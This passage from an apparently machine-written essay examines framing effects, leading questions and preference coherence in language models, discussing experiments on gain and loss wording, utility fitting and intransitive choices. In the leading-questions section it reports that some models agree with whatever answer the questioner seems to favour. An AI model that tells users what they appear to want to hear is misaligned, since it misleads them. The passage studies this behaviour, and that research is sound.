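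Other prompts added a sentence such as "Person A often spends more", which breaks the equivalence by giving new information. That information still doesn't excuse the errors, because the problem states what each person spent on this occasion. Inferring facts from wording might help a model guess a missing number, but it doesn't justify answering that 25 is larger than 30 when both numbers are given.

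The errors became less common when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A model that gets the comparison right after reasoning must have been able to use the numbers, even if it didn't when it had to answer in one word. The model is like the person who can't think of a word ending in "mt" but recognises "dreamt". Such cases suggest that we should say which task we mean when we credit a model with knowing something.

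In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested eight models on questions about stereotypes. Each question followed a short story about two people. The story didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was always "Unknown". On average, the models' bias towards stereotypes was about twice as large when the question asked about something negative as when it asked about something neutral or positive. The two kinds of question are not equivalent, and neither are the statements in the paper's opening example, that men are more rational than women and that women are more emotional than men. But neither kind of question justifies naming one of the two people.

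### Leading questions and different tasks

Other experiments change more than the description. In *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a person wants to take a national chain to a small claims court but doesn't know which office to name, because the local store has closed. The correct classification is "courts". Some prompts ask, "Is this a courts question?", others ask whether it is a consumer question, and others add a premise that favours one answer. Kim and colleagues report that a model can have high average accuracy and still almost never get every version of a question right.

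These are leading questions. "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?" have different correct answers here, so a model that says yes to both has made a mistake. It may have learned to agree with whatever the questioner seems to think. This is not a framing effect, which would involve responding differently to equivalent descriptions.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the emphasis of moral, medical and legal dilemmas, for example by turning "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone could reasonably treat these two posts differently, since a contested idea need not be harmful. The models changed 28.6% of their decisions on average across three kinds of rewording. But plain paraphrases also changed roughly 18% of decisions, so the intended framing was not responsible for much of the instability.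 More vivid descriptions changed no more decisions than paraphrases did.

Some experiments on gains and losses compare different bets rather than two descriptions of the same bet. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that models trained for mathematical reasoning were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were sensitive to it. But their loss version replaced an 80% chance of gaining 5,000 with an 80% chance of losing 5,000, and a sure gain of 3,500 with a sure loss of 3,500. A cautious person might take the sure amount both times without contradicting herself, but their measure would count her as inconsistent. So the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models treat equivalent descriptions alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models Ge and colleagues tested, gave different advice under the two wordings in 33% of Zhang and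 colleagues' cases.

### Have models learned to draw inferences from wording?

A model might have a reason to respond differently to logically equivalent prompts. If writers' choice of words conveys information beyond the literal meaning, a model that predicts text well will probably learn the pattern. It might then rate a treatment more highly after reading "85% survive" because it has learned that treatments described this way are usually better than the alternatives.

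None of the experiments above measured whether this happens. An experimenter could find out by adapting the yoked design that Leong, McKenzie and colleagues used with imaginary basketball recruits:

1. In one set of conversations, the model reads either "85% survive" or "15% die" and rates the treatment.
2. In a second set, it reads one of the same descriptions and estimates how many patients survive on the usual treatment.
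3. In a third set, it reads both figures for the new treatment, along with one of the estimates from the second set, and rates the new treatment.

Suppose the model estimates a usual survival rate of 78% after reading "survive" and 84% after reading "die". In the third set, the new treatment would then look seven points better than usual in some conversations and only one point better in others. If the ratings in the third set differ by as much as those in the first, the difference between the estimates is large enough to explain the framing effect. If the estimates in the second set don't differ, they can't explain it.

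This test would be more informative with a model than with people, because the same model can complete each of the three stages without remembering the others. If the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, researchers could also train a copy on text in which writers use "die" for the better treatments, while death remains unpleasant everywhere else. The inference account predicts that the copy would then rate treatments more highly after reading "15% die".

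Zhang and colleagues found that putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the rate of changes in advice from 34.2% to 6.7%. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested the same remedy for people, but doubted that people could apply it consistently. The result suggests that most of the effect comes from how the probability appears in the prompt. It doesn't show whether models draw inferences from the usual wording or respond only to its tone, because a standard form would prevent both.

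If a model has learned to draw inferences from how a question is worded, that would explain its answers but not always justify them. Zhang and colleagues' prompts came from fixed templates, so the wording carried no information about the treatment or investment. When a real user asks for advice, her wording may show what she hopes or fears, but her fear of an operation doesn't make it less likely to succeed.

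### Close options and distant ones

If a model's preferences are incomplete, as Priya's are about her two apartments, wording should affect its choices between closely matched options but not when one option is clearly better. Some results fit this prediction. Only 0.63% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons switched between "yes" and "no". All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", as we would expect if wording mattered mainly in borderline cases.

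Chandramouli and Gernand provide another partial test. In some conversations, models could read up to four cards about the options, covering matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they should have made the sure option look clearly better. The table gives the gap in sure choices between gain and loss wording, in percentage points:

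| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

For five of the six models, the gap was much smaller with four cards than with none. But the cards also described outcomes in both positive and negative terms, and the format of the conversation changed, so the smaller gaps may have other causes. GPT-4o-mini's gap is harder to explain away, because it was slightly larger after the model had read up to four cards of mostly bad news about the gamble.

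Even a clean result of this kind would not show that a model's preferences are incomplete, because complete but noisy preferences predict the same pattern. Suppose a model chooses the sure option with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(d + f)),

where d measures how much better the sure option is for the model, and f is a push from the wording. When d is 0, a push of 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%. When d is 4, the same push raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The push is equally strong both times, but it hardly shows when one option is much better.

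An experimenter could look for real gaps in a model's preferences by slightly improving one option and letting the model decline to choose, but models may not decline even when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models, when applying a list of preferences that left some options unranked, almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", on one task. Both answered every matching question correctly when the list did settle the comparison. If models rarely acknowledge gaps in preferences they are given to read, then choosing an option is weak evidence that their own preferences have no gaps.

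### Do models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that models do have coherent preferences, and that larger models have more coherent ones. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), Mazeika's team had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. The team then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. The results held up when the team rephrased the prompts, translated them into seven languages or added unrelated text.

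A good fit to one set of choices doesn't guarantee that a model's choices will make sense in new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) therefore took 100 outcomes from the same collection and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. Improving an outcome should never make a coherent model less likely to choose it over a given alternative.

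On average, models chose the outcome over an alternative at least as often after each improvement in only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences. But when models compared two versions of the outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. So a model could prefer the fifth version to the fourth, yet choose the fourth more often than the fifth when each was compared with the same alternative.

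Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models more than size did. With reasoning, the share of sequences without a dip rose from 25% to 58% for the smallest model, from 54% to 74% for the middle one and from 41% to 59% for the largest. But it fell from 80% to 71% for GLM-4.5, so reasoning doesn't always help.

Each step of the measure rests on 20 choices, and a single choice the other way can make a sequence fail, even if the model chooses better versions more often overall. But a sequence also passes if the model picks the outcome every time in all seven versions, which reveals little about how it handles close comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues show that models' choices are less orderly than a good overall fit suggests. The choices still have some order, since the version of an outcome helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

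Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether models' inconsistent choices are only noise around a single ranking. If they are, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Seven models broke this rule too often for noise to be a plausible explanation, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

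Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking. For the car dilemmas, they estimated the equivalent of about one ranking for Gemma 4 31B and nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They suggest that models absorb conflicting values from the many people who wrote their training text. But the same method gave nearly five rankings for one small model's answers about which of two cities has more people. That question is factual, so conflicting values presumably don't explain the result. Extra rankings can also come from confusion or from using different cues in different comparisons.

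Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare countries or outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. Broad rankings across different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but rankings within a kind changed considerably. The implied rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a factor of about 2.5 in the median case. Changing the task had a far larger effect than paraphrasing the prompt.

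These prompts set different tasks, rather than describing the same task in different words. A ghostwriter might call one country "cooler" in a Reddit post and another in a school essay without changing her mind. The results therefore don't prove that a model holds conflicting preferences, but they make it risky to infer its general values from its answers to one kind of prompt.

The same caution applies to work on stated and revealed preferences. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then about specific cases. One prompt asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and another tells the model that it is Peter and has to choose between two women. Peter's choice can differ from the model's general answer without contradicting it, because he doesn't have to be typical. A better example of inconsistency is a model that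 agrees it should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs but then calls a nurse "she" and an engineer "he". But the prompt allows only those two pronouns, so the evidence has to come from the pattern across many jobs rather than any one answer.

Gu and colleagues also cite Khan and colleagues (2025), who found that models answer cultural questions inconsistently across prompts. Such findings conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' broader claim, but both could be partly right. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes being coherent about the economic content of a choice from being unaffected by irrelevant features of the prompt. For example, a model could always choose more money over less and still favour whichever of two closely matched options comes first.

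### What would the preferences belong to?

A person who sees both versions of the disease problem may remember her first answer when she gives her second. A model in a new conversation has no memory of earlier conversations, so experimenters can question it repeatedly and measure how often it gives each answer under each wording, rather than inferring this from two groups of people.

With no cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in 100% of gain prompts and 38% of loss prompts. A random answer to a gain prompt and a random answer to a loss prompt would therefore differ 62% of the time. But if the 38% rate applied equally to every loss prompt, two answers to the same loss prompt would also differ 47% of the time (2 × 0.38 × 0.62). The model has a clear tendency to gamble more when the prompt describes losses, but a single answer isn't enough to show it.

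The lack of memory creates the different problem of deciding what is supposed to have the preference. One candidate is the model itself, the trained program that produces every conversation. Another is the persona, or character, that the model presents. Ajayi and colleagues mention both the view that models are superpositions of many possible characters and more recent evidence that personas correspond to stable patterns inside a model. A third candidate is a single conversation, which has its own history.

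Whether we attribute preferences to the model or to each conversation affects what counts as a contradiction. If each conversation has its own preferences, two conversations that give opposite answers are no more inconsistent than two students who disagree about the disease problem. If the preferences belong to the model, the same model has given both answers, and we need to ask whether it has an unstable preference, an incomplete one or none.

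The evidence doesn't yet favour one candidate. Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for each prompt because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier answers. A conversation can therefore be more coherent than the model behind it, although the model may only be following those answers, as people do when they treat their own choices as precedents. Chawla and colleagues' mixture doesn't settle the question, because it allows a different ranking for every comparison. If each conversation kept to one ranking, researchers should be able to predict later answers from a few early ones, even on unrelated pairs.

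### The same standard for people and models

Philosophers have proposed criteria specifically for attributing attitudes to models. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein suggest that something inside a model counts as belief-like if it is accurate, coherent and uniform across topics, and the model uses it to produce its answers. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start instead from interpretationism, the approach of Davidson and Dennett.

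A model might represent survival in the same way under both wordings and still give different answers, so framing effects don't rule out an internal belief. Researchers can look for such a belief more directly in a model than in a person. Hwang and colleagues examined their models' computation layer by layer and found that the prompts that changed a decision diverged from the others mainly in the middle and final layers. This is compatible with the models first understanding the facts in the same way under both wordings and the wording affecting only later processing. But the method measured how strongly each layer favoured one answer and didn't test whether that layer represented the facts correctly.

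An interpreter would ask how much of a model's behaviour an attribution explains. "GPT-4.1 prefers the sure option" is a poor summary of its choices without cards, but a good one of its choices after it has read four. On a dispositional theory, we could describe when the model chooses the sure option without insisting that it either has or lacks the preference. Some philosophers would add that a preference requires feelings or consciousness, in which case no pattern of choices would be enough.

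If framing effects alone show that models have no preferences, they show the same about people. The share of students choosing the sure programme differed by 50 percentage points between Tversky and Kahneman's two groups, which is within the range that Chandramouli and Gernand found for models. If incomplete preferences or inferences from wording can explain framing effects in people without implying that people have no preferences, they can in principle do the same for models, provided the evidence is equally good.

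There may be reasons to treat people and models differently. People have needs, memories and long-term plans that support attributing beliefs and preferences to them even when their answers to a questionnaire conflict. Nora's preference for a treatment could show in what she dreads and how she arranges her summer, whereas a short experiment on a model provides only its answers. Models' answers also change under ordinary paraphrases. These differences justify asking for more evidence about models, but they don't show that framing effects rule out beliefs and preferences in models while being no evidence against them in people.

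The opposite double standard is to accept a model's consistent answers as proof that it has values when we wouldn't accept a person's. The anchoring experiments showed that people's consistent answers are poor evidence that they had a preference beforehand. A model's consistent answers may be even weaker evidence, because it has learned from many examples of people answering consistently.

Models may also have learned from accounts of the experiments. After reading cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak described in terms of deaths, where it did so 73% of the time. GPT-4o showed the same exception. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that this scenario closely resembles the published disease problem, so the models may have been reproducing a familiar pattern, though the mention of deaths could also explain the result. For the same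 reason, experimenters would normally exclude a person who had read Tversky and Kahneman's paper.
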